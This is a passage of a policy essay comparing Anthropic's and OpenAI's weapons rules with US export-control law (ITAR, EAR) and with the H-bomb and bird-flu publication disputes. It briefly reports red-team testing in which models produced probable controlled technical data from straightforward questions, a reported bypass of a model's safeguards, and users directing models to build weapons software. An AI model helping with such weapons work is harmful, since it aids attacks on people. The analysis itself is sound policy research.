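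Analysts can also run into rules outside the weapons section. Anthropic bans tracking "a person or their property" without consent, including through data that somebody has already collected, and gives battlefield management as an example. It is unclear whether a missile silo or a warship counts as a person's property in this sense. The Iran-linked user who compiled handbooks for attacking US naval forces is a clearer case. That user built a roster of American personnel, and Anthropic bans compiling dossiers on individuals to harm them. It also bans facilitating violence against people or property. This user's work, the most harmful open-source work in the September threat report, therefore breaks rules that are not about designing weapons.

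### What changed at Anthropic

The November text is the fifth since September 2023, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). The weapons rules have become more specific over that time. AIChief's *Anthropic Expands Safety Rules for Claude AI* reports that the 2025 revision named high-yield explosives and nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, where an older rule had covered weapons, explosives and harmful materials in general. Anthropic's own announcement, *Usage policy update* (2025), covered hacking, political content, law enforcement and consumer products but did not mention the weapons change.

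Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules, and that they draw on misuse seen over the past year, including weapons development. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on an article in The Verge, describes a larger change. It says Anthropic widened its weapons ban to cover the software and components that make weapons work, and the arming of drones and other autonomous vehicles. It adds that the company had found several attempts to build guidance or control software with Claude.

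"Clarify" probably better describes the change's effect on enforcement, because Anthropic had already banned the anti-torpedo user under the old rule against weapons design, even though that user had produced only documents and software, not hardware. The change matters more for users, since a programmer could have read a ban on designing weapons without thinking of flight controllers.

The new wording follows the September cases closely. "Targeting" and "engagement" describe the Chinese air-defence suite, the clause on unmanned platforms describes the Russian drone swarm, and the clause on software describes the adapted autopilot in Yemen. Nothing in the new wording describes the study of the microwave weapon. Anthropic knew about that case when it rewrote the section but did not add the assessment of foreign weapons to the list. This is indirect evidence that the company doesn't consider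 such assessment misuse in itself, although it may have thought that its country rules were enough.

Anthropic also changed its enforcement rules. According to Rijo's comparison of the two texts, the company could previously act if it learned that a user had violated the policy, and can now act if it suspects a violation. It has also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access. The lower threshold matters to weapons analysts because their questions often look like a designer's. The policy now also says that running into an automatic block "does not by itself indicate a violation", which gives some protection to an analyst whose range calculation trips a classifier.

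### OpenAI's one line on weapons

OpenAI covers the subject in a single item on its list of prohibited uses: "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had the same wording, so OpenAI did not change it after the AI-assisted weapons projects came to light in 2026.

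Such a short rule leaves more to the company's judgement. "Development" presumably includes design, testing and software, but OpenAI doesn't mention software or components. Its rule is broader than Anthropic's in other respects, because it bans help with using weapons and with procuring them, even legally. Read literally, that would cover a defence ministry's study of how many interceptors to buy. Like Anthropic, OpenAI neither bans nor explicitly protects assessing, estimating or explaining.

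Another item on the list is more likely to affect analysts. It bars using OpenAI's services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". A defence ministry's analyst clearly needs approval, unlike a student writing an essay. An arms-control institute that briefs officials might need it too, but OpenAI does not define a national-security purpose. Threat assessment exists to inform warning, defence or policy, which sounds very much like such a purpose. The policy can therefore stop an analyst whose work involves no weapons development, because of who will read it.

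This approval rule covers uses that OpenAI once banned outright. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (Biddle, 2024) reported that until 10 January 2024, OpenAI listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among the banned activities with a high risk of physical harm. The company then dropped the military ban and kept the one on weapons. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes a spokesperson's explanation that users still could not harm people or develop weapons, but that some national-security work fitted OpenAI's mission, such as securing open-source software with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company declined to clarify whether the ban on harming others covered every military use apart from weapons development.

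The old wording would have been worse for analysts, since assessing a foreign army's missiles is military work in any ordinary sense. OpenAI wrote in its change log that it made the edit to be clearer. According to the log, OpenAI also used to judge uses in advance. Developers had to wait for the company to approve their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. National security is now one of the few areas where users again need permission first.

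### What OpenAI tells its models

Unlike the user rules, which restrict the purpose of the work, OpenAI's instructions to its models mostly restrict the content of answers. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. The rule has the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither a user nor a company building on the model can switch it off. It specifically names nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and the model must withhold any steps towards making, obtaining or using them. The rule does not name conventional weapons, but in one of its examples the model refuses to explain how to build a remotely detonated bomb.

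Under the Spec, the model should give neutral facts about dual-use topics but leave out step-by-step instructions and any "calculations, or strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". This rule is hard to apply to weapons analysis, which consists largely of calculations and strategic insights, because the model has to decide which of them could amplify the risk. Working out the V-2's range from published figures adds no risk, and a sensible model would do it. Describing where a country's radar coverage is thin might add some, and the Spec offers no way to judge how much is too much.

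None of the rule's examples involves a question about another country's weapon, so they don't show where assessing such a weapon becomes helping to design it. Two of them are also easy to judge. In one, a user asks whether Ebola is on the US government's list of regulated pathogens, and the model answers that it is. In the other, a user with a tiny sample of a dangerous substance asks how to make more, and the model refuses.

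Under the Spec, a model may translate, summarise or classify text that a user pastes in, even if it would not be allowed to write the same material itself. It may not add dangerous detail, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant to cause harm. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the content, so transforming it adds little risk. An analyst could therefore have the model translate a foreign missile manual. The reasoning is weaker for translation than for spell-checking, because someone who can't read a manual can't use its content, but OpenAI is right that other tools translate too. Asking a model to criticise and improve each draft, as the anti-torpedo user did, would go well beyond this allowance.

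OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations and other evidence to infer a user's intent, which could help with weapons questions that include a flight log.

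The 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the versions and finds that the most serious prohibitions are unchanged, the order of authority is essentially the same, and the document as a whole is similar in practice. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't clarify difficult cases. The older examples on hazardous information have the same flaw. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character.

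In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says its model should be willing to discuss violence with someone who wants to understand its history or prevent it, for example, but should leave out operational detail. The company concedes that the line can be subtle.

### Seven requests under three sets of rules

The table applies these rules to seven requests. Unless otherwise noted, each request comes from someone with no government client, such as a journalist or a student. "Allowed" means no rule forbids the request. "No clear rule" means it is unclear from the wording whether the rules forbid it.

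| Request | Anthropic's rules for users | OpenAI's rules for users | OpenAI's instructions to the model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile's published range | Allowed | Allowed | Answer |
| A range estimate from photographs | Allowed | Allowed | No clear rule: depends on whether the calculation adds risk |
| Whether a test claim is credible | Allowed | Allowed | Answer |
| Weaknesses of a foreign air-defence system | No clear rule: banned if it helps an attack | No clear rule: banned if it helps someone use a weapon | General facts; no clear rule on how specific to be |
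| A simulation of an engagement | No clear rule: banned if it serves to test or aim real weapons | No clear rule: banned if it serves to develop, buy or use weapons | No clear rule |
| Why a test failed | Allowed for an outside analyst, banned for the weapon's developer | Allowed for an outside analyst, banned for the weapon's developer | General explanation; no detailed repair steps |
| Guidance code for a weapon | Banned | Banned | Refuse |

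If the same person worked for a defence ministry, every entry in OpenAI's column for users would depend on the company's approval, even the entry for a range that anyone can look up. OpenAI can't be worried about questions like that, but its rule has no exception for trivial ones.

Answers to the air-defence question could vary widely. Any textbook explains that ground radars struggle to detect low-flying aircraft because the Earth curves. A list of particular radar sites, with the gaps between them and the best hour to fly through, is part of an attack plan. Anthropic's ban on targeting appears in the clause about software and components, so it might not cover a target list written as prose, but the separate ban on facilitating violence would. Most of what defence analysts publish falls between the textbook and the attack plan, including studies of whether an ally's air defences would hold,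 and neither company has written a rule for it.

Simulations raise a similar problem. An analyst who models a missile salvo against a port to see how many interceptors the port would need is not obviously testing a weapon, but would be if the same program were running a real missile's control software. Anthropic bans software "for the testing or operation of weapons". The word "for" makes the ban depend on the software's purpose, which can change even when the code doesn't. The Chinese researcher's air-defence suite might have passed as a study until its default scenario became a set of targets in Taiwan and it began assigning flights to them.

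The two kinds of rule differ most in the case of the failed test. The rocket's owner and the outside analyst both know whether they are developing a weapon, but the model may be unable to determine this. Under the Spec, the model would give a general explanation without detailed steps, which would serve the analyst fairly well. It would also help the owner somewhat, though much less than interpreting the flight data would.

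Anthropic's rule on guidance code is easy to apply when the user mentions the weapon. Anthropic permits code that steers a civilian drone. If the drone flies where people may be present and acts on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it, and its safety limits must work independently of the model. Those requirements don't apply if a qualified person reviews the code before it runs. Anthropic forbids guidance code for a weapon, however much human review it gets. But code for a weapon can be nearly the same as code for a civilian drone, so a user building a weapon can break the rule without giving the model any reason to refuse, by leaving out what the drone will carry.

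## How export-control law separates description from assistance

US arms-export law defines information about a weapon separately from help with a weapon, and restricts the help more tightly. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, govern what Americans may send to foreign persons or do for them. Broadly, foreign persons are people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, as well as foreign companies and governments. An engineer in Ohio who designs a missile for an American firm, with only American colleagues, therefore needs no export licence, although doing the same work with Claude would break Anthropic's usage policy.

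### The munitions list and technical data

The ITAR start from the US Munitions List, which sorts military equipment, called "defense articles", into 21 categories. The State Department lists items that give a "critical military or intelligence advantage" and weapons with an inherently military function. *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Signal Further Expansion* (Stagg, 2025) reports revisions to 15 of the categories in 2025. The list covers types of equipment regardless of which country makes them, so an American who works on a missile that a foreign country builds for its own army can also come under the ITAR.

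The control list also covers some analysts' tools. In August 2026 the State Department (2026) extended an entry that keeps certain intelligence-analytics software controlled. An analyst may therefore be free to publish a finding but need a licence to export the program that produced it.

Once an item is on the list, the rules on technical data apply. *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this mainly as information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article, such as drawings, photographs, plans or instructions. Classified information about defense articles also counts, as does software directly related to them. The word "required" narrows the definition considerably. Lewis's estimate of the length of the missile over Lamerd, for example, is information about a weapon, but nobody would need it to build one.

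The same section excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, such as the rocket equation. It also excludes basic marketing information on an item's function or purpose, general descriptions of a system, and information in the public domain. The V-2 calculation uses only commonly taught principles and published figures, so it contains no technical data.

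"Public domain" has a narrower meaning in export-control law than in ordinary speech. The information must be published and generally accessible through channels that the rules list. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists sales at newsstands and bookstores. The channels also include libraries and fundamental research at universities, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, university research loses this status if the researchers accept restrictions on publishing it, or if government funding comes with specific access controls. A missile manual leaked to a web forum is easy to find but may not be in the public domain.

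### Help that needs approval even when every fact is public

*§ 120.32 Defense service*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the ITAR's third concept, the defense service. It includes assistance to a foreign person, in the form of training or otherwise, in designing, developing, making, testing, repairing, modifying, operating, using or destroying a defense article. The assistance can take place in the United States or abroad. Defense services also include giving a foreign person controlled technical data and providing military training to foreign forces, including military advice.

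This definition contains none of the exclusions for technical data, and § 124.1 in the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 CFR Part 124* shows why this matters. An American needs the State Department's approval before providing a defense service, whether or not any technical data changes hands. For example, approval is required even when all the information the American relies on "is in the public domain". The 2012 edition, *ITAR Part 124*, has the same sentence. Under § 125.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an exporter also can't use a licence for technical data to cover technical assistance without separate approval.

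An engineer may send a foreign missile team textbooks on control theory without exporting any technical data. If the engineer then reads the team's flight log and tells them which chapter explains the fault, that is a defense service, even though the advice contains nothing secret. The team already had the facts but needed someone to pick out the relevant one and apply it to the rocket. Claude did the same sort of work for the group in Yemen.

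The distinction between technical data and defense services is the closest existing law comes to separating informing from helping. Whether information counts as technical data depends on its content, regardless of who reads it. The test for a defense service looks at what the American does, for whom and with what equipment. The result depends largely on whether there is a live project, which is one of the two features that best separate design from analysis.

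The rules also treat helping a customer keep a weapon working as less sensitive than helping to improve it. Under § 124.2, Americans may train a foreign customer in the basic operation and maintenance of equipment lawfully exported to that customer, without a separate agreement. NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden can get further maintenance help for American-made equipment, including overhauls and like-for-like replacement of parts. The exemption excludes source code, design methodology, engineering analysis, manufacturing know-how and any upgrade that improves the equipment's performance. It also doesn't apply to missile technology listed by the main international control regime.

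Export-control law could restrict some threat assessments. A study, written for a foreign air force, of how to knock out a rival's radar could fall under both "destroying" a defense article and giving "military advice" to foreign forces. The State Department (2024) proposed also controlling paid help with a foreign government's intelligence activities, including "providing analysis for" them, even if no defense article is involved, because it reasoned that analysis alone can give a critical advantage. The proposal exempted advice made up entirely of commonly taught principles, and the department wrote that it did not mean to cover hobbyists who comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine.

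The regulations did not include that proposal as of June 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) listed a final rule among the State Department's plans in September 2025, after attempts to redefine defense services in 2011, 2013 and 2015. According to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*, the department has since opened a review of the munitions list and related definitions, with comments due by 30 November 2026. The treatment of paid analysis could therefore still change.

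### Three requests under the arms rules

Suppose an American consultant receives three requests from abroad. In the first, a Brazilian journalist asks how far a foreign missile can fly, given its masses and burn time. This type of missile is on the munitions list, but the inputs are public, the equations are in textbooks, and a maximum range is close to a general system description. Answering is not a defense service either, because the journalist isn't designing, testing or using the missile. The consultant almost certainly needs no licence.

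The second request comes from an engineer in another country, who sends the flight log of a guided rocket and asks which control setting to change. Even if the answer contains only textbook control theory, and so no technical data, it is assistance in testing and developing a defense article, and the consultant needs approval. If the log came from a crop-spraying drone, the munitions list would probably not cover it and the ITAR would not apply. The consultant therefore has to find out what the vehicle is, which the log may not show.

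In the third case, a foreign defence ministry offers to pay a consultant for a study, based on satellite images, of the gaps in a neighbour's air defences. The study may contain no fact that is itself controlled. Whether it is a defense service depends on how a lawyer reads "military advice" and "destroying", and on whether the ministry wants to plan its own defence budget or a raid. Under the 2024 proposal, the consultant would probably need approval because the customer is a foreign defence ministry and is paying for the work. Publishing the same general findings in a book that anyone can buy would be much harder to describe as assistance to a foreign person.

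### The commerce and nuclear rules

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use goods, software and technology, along with some less sensitive military items. They exclude published information, which they define more broadly than the ITAR do. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel explain in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that information counts as published once it is on a public website, provided there are no restrictions on sharing it further.

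Fundamental research is also outside the commerce rules. Oklahoma State University defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A government right to review a paper before publication and withhold permission counts as such a restriction, but a general reminder in a contract that export laws exist does not, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The commerce rules exempt ordinary university courses, whereas the munitions rules treat instruction on munitions-list items as a defense service, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Export Control Definitions*.

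An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a release must reveal the technology. Under a 2016 rule, neither a brief look at an item nor the mere possibility of access is necessarily enough.

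The US Commerce Department also requires Americans to get a licence before supporting many foreign missile, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, even if they supply no controlled item. Sanctions impose further restrictions, and Stony Brook University warns that sending even public information to a sanctioned country may need a licence.

The Energy Department regulates nuclear work separately. Under its rule, 10 CFR 810, Americans need authorisation to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad. The rule covers help with civilian power reactors as well as military programmes, and technical assistance includes instruction, training and consulting. The department has approved many kinds of reactor work in advance for a list of friendly countries, but enrichment and reprocessing need specific approval. The rule exempts publicly available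 information and the results of fundamental research. It has no sentence as plain as the one in § 124.1, so it is less clear whether a consultant may tailor public information to a particular foreign enrichment plant.

European law depends more than American law on what the person giving the help knows. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation defines technical assistance broadly enough to include advice by telephone. Providers need authorisation if a national authority has told them that the equipment may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Providers who already know this must report it. The regulation exempts assistance that only passes on public-domain information, and it leaves most help with conventional arms to national law. Britain's Export Control Order 2008 likewise restricts technical assistance if the provider knows, or has heard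 from the government, that it is for weapons of mass destruction.

### The professor and the drone project

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control the airflow over a drone's wings with ionised gas. He let two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, work with the project's data without a licence. In 2006 he also took project documents on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export-control officer had warned him not to. A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

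A federal appeals court upheld Roth's conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011). The Arms Export Control Act makes only wilful violations a crime. Roth argued that prosecutors therefore had to prove knowledge that the data were on the munitions list, but the court held it was enough that Roth knew the conduct was unlawful. The court also rejected the argument that the data fell outside the list because the work was still at an experimental stage.

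Prosecutors did not have to show that either student was building a weapon, or that anyone in China had used the documents. Nobody prosecuted Roth for his textbooks on plasma engineering, which readers in any country could buy. He could lawfully publish the general science but could not share one project's data with either student. Because those data were unpublished, the case is a weaker guide to assistance that uses only public facts, and it did not test the sentence in § 124.1 that matters most for AI assistants.

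### Whether a model's answer is an export

Khawam and Schnabel argue that existing law covers what models write. The definition of technical data depends on what the information is for, so a schematic for a missile's guidance system is controlled whether an engineer draws it or a model generates it. Their institute, the Law Reform Institute, worked with a former State Department classification expert to test models from four leading US developers on several munitions-list categories. Using only straightforward questions, the testers got every model to produce information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and they kept the categories secret, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the result. The tests date from 2025, and models have become much better at engineering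 since then.

Khawam and Schnabel give three reasons why a model's answers may not be in the public domain, even though models learn from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contains. Some of its training text may never have passed through the channels that the ITAR recognise. And an answer to one user is not itself a publication. The first reason is the strongest. The third adds little when the answer only repeats what is in a library book, because that information is public whoever repeats it.

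Their argument concerns information, but most of the help in the September weapons cases was closer to a service. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* advises American companies that helping foreigners design, troubleshoot or integrate a targeting system can be a defense service even if no file changes hands. The firm has human engineers in mind, and it is an open question whether a company "furnishes assistance" when its model does the troubleshooting. The company could be compared to a calculator manufacturer, which doesn't provide engineering services to its customers. But a model that reads a flight log, finds the fault and rewrites the code does what a consultant would do, and the company runs it on its own computers throughout. If the State Department treated that work as a defense service, the public-domain exclusion would not protect the company.

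Another question is who counts as the exporter. The foreign user receives the information, so Khawam and Schnabel conclude that the exporter is most plausibly the company that built the model and gives the user access to it. The commerce rules support this conclusion, because they define the exporter as the person with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. This reasoning fits a closed model such as Claude, but it fits an open-weight model much less well. If an American user asks for the information and emails it abroad, that user is the more obvious exporter.

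Criminal liability under the arms-export law requires wilfulness, as in Roth's case, so a company that has no idea what a user is building would be hard to convict. Civil liability is strict, so a company may still be liable even if a user tricked its model. A company that discovers a foreign missile project on its service and lets the work continue would be in a far worse position than one that bans the account.

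Full compliance may be impossible. Classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours, and the result can depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Khawam and Schnabel think that refusing everything the rules might cover would severely limit the models' usefulness for research and teaching, while Chinese developers would face no such limits. They want the agencies to set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and to accept that no filter will catch everything. Companies can reduce their legal exposure by blocking whole countries, but they still can't tell which users elsewhere are foreign persons.

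### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

By late 2025, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on the answers AI models give. According to Perkins Coie, a January 2025 Commerce rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the parameters that make up a model, and ordinary users of a closed model never receive them. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May.

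The government took a much broader position in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government was concerned about hacking after researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic countered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had found only minor, already known flaws. Because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts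 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that an export-control order might cover: a model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and all access to it. Weights fit the law best, but they stay on the company's servers. Access fits worst because, as Mayer Brown points out, the Commerce Department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have that power.

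Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Giving a foreign national the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If laborious extraction doesn't count there, it is hard to see why it should count for a chatbot.

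The theory that matters for weapons questions concerns a model's outputs. Rozenshtein thinks that answers which help someone develop or use a controlled item arguably fall under the Commerce Department's definition of technology. An answer on the user's screen has plainly reached the user, so the dispute about access does not apply. But the June letter named whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. Companies can therefore learn little from it about how either department would treat an explanation of a rocket failure.

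The courts have not settled the matter either. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the restrictions, an American legal-software firm with developers in Canada sued to challenge the order.

### The free-speech objection

If explaining how a weapon works is speech, requiring a government licence to explain it looks like a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than almost any other limit on speech. The government faced this objection in 1979, when it tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Code has some protection too, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment covers source code. Legion LegalTech argues in its complaint that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which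 Congress has exempted from some sanctions powers. The argument's weakness is that this exemption belongs to a different statute from the one behind the commerce rules.

The government replies that published information, taught principles and fundamental research are already excluded from most controls, so the rules leave public debate about weapons largely unrestricted. The remaining controls cover help for particular people, which the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to restrict. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups "expert advice or assistance", even advice on petitioning the United Nations. The Court stressed that people could still speak and write independently about the groups. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, and Cremean (2025), in an article on the Export Control Reform Act, expects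 them to uphold agencies' export decisions.

The legal case for control is much stronger for assistance than for description. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), which concerned help to a French firm with missile technology, an appeals court upheld the arms-export rules but read them narrowly, as covering only information significantly and directly related to specific items on the munitions list. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. On that reading, a company that answers an anonymous question about control theory has a good defence, but one that debugs a program labelled as guidance software does not.

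Nobody yet knows how courts would apply these cases to a model. They might treat an answer as the company's speech, as information the user has a right to receive, or as the output of a product. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to wait for a ruling, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. They could adopt the distinction in § 124.1 as their own policy, explaining published facts to anyone but declining to apply them to a user's weapon. They could also apply it to Americans, whom the export rules mostly leave out.

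## How scientists and governments have handled dangerous but public knowledge

Two disputes did much to shape how the United States handles dangerous knowledge. The first, in 1979, was over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, and the second, in 2011 and 2012, was over two papers on bird flu. In both cases, officials or their advisers accepted that the public could learn the main point but tried to hold back technical details, which became public within a year anyway.

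### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had assembled it from public sources, without access to classified documents. The magazine asked the US Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials answered that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government went to court.

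Export-control law excludes public-domain facts from its definition of technical data. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. The definition applies wherever the data came from. This can be read to mean that a citizen who works out a weapon's design in a library has created secret information, which lawyers call "born secret".

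The government conceded that some of Morland's facts were public, but it also made the broader claim that it could censor public facts that become dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated." Under this compilation argument, a collection can be sensitive even when none of its parts is.

On 26 March a federal judge barred the magazine from publishing the technical passages. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, explained why the article was worth more than its sources. Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. Public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type the United States used.

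The judge's example of what a skilled reader can do was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor's method needs little more than the radius of the fireball at a known moment and the density of the air:

energy ≈ air density × radius⁵ ÷ time²

A radius of 140 metres after 0.025 seconds gives about 10¹⁴ joules, or roughly 25 kilotons of TNT. The example shows that a secret can be worked out from public material. But Taylor's result is weapons analysis, because it gives the size of the explosion without showing how to cause one, whereas Morland's article was about how the bomb works.

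Judge Warren did not think the article was a recipe. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote. But he worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. In the late 1930s, for example, French physicists studying the chain reaction had left a seemingly elementary step out of their equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. By 1979, some 26 years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one. Warren was estimating what is now called uplift, and he measured it in time saved.

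The injunction supports the compilation argument less than it seems to, because the court also relied on facts it thought were new and on a statute that has no equivalent for missiles or drones. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the American weapons programme, swore that the article's central concepts were not in the public literature at all, and the judge agreed.

Warren also relied on a "disparity of risk". A court could later reverse a wrongful ban on publication, but wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, thought people did need them, because official secrecy otherwise kept the public from checking what the government told it.

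### Why the case settled nothing

Because the injunction was preliminary, the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning and irreparable harm, and a full trial would have followed. Before issuing it, the court proposed that a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer negotiate the deletions, but the parties did not agree.

The magazine appealed, but in September 1979, before the court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case because it no longer had a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No higher court has decided whether the government may ban a compilation of public facts about the bomb.

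By objecting to particular passages, the Department of Energy also confirmed to the magazine that they were broadly right, and the judge's published findings suggested the same. An assistant can make this mistake on a small scale. If it corrects every wrong guess about a classified design but refuses to discuss the right one, the refusal reveals which guess is right. It has to decide whether to answer based on what the user is asking for, regardless of whether the guess is true.

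Assistants do a lot of compiling. Given a broad question, a model picks the relevant facts out of many documents, discards the wrong ones and puts the rest in order, which is close to the skill the judge saw in Morland. "It's all on the internet" is therefore a weaker defence for a model's answer than for any single page behind it, and the difference is larger when the skill is scarce. Few people outside the weapons laboratories had it in 1979, but anyone can now run an open-weight model that gathers and sorts documents.

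The compilation argument also needs a limit, because every piece of open-source weapons analysis is a compilation. Lewis and Eveleth combined satellite images of one desert with what they knew of a training area elsewhere to work out a fact that China had not announced. A government could call almost any such study sensitive. A more useful test is what a reader could do with the compiled information. An account of how a weapon's parts work together may save a builder years, whereas knowing how many of the weapons exist or how far they fly saves almost no time. An attacker, though, might value a list of their locations.

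### The bird flu papers

In 1979, the Federation of American Scientists warned the court that genetic engineering might one day raise the same conflict. In autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands submitted a paper on the H5N1 bird flu virus to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed over half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Both groups had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans.

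The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on legitimate biology that others could misuse. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that neither journal publish in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The journals could print the findings but should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Authorised researchers would still get everything, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. The board could not enforce its recommendation. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was also no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after the scientists had submitted them.

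In March 2012 the board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature, receiving a classified security briefing, and questioning the authors. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), NSABB unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne, so the data were "not immediately enabling". They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding that information could damage international cooperation on flu.

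The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and found it "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefit, because existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible virus in time and the mutations that arise in nature might differ from those in the manuscript.

The reversal also had a more practical reason. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for getting the details to those who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The NSABB report gives more weight to the new evidence, but the whole board, including the dissenters, agreed that such a channel was critically needed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

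Both famous attempts at redaction failed, but that doesn't show that redaction usually fails. Scientists who drop a paragraph before submitting a paper don't make the news, and nobody has counted how often this happens.

### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

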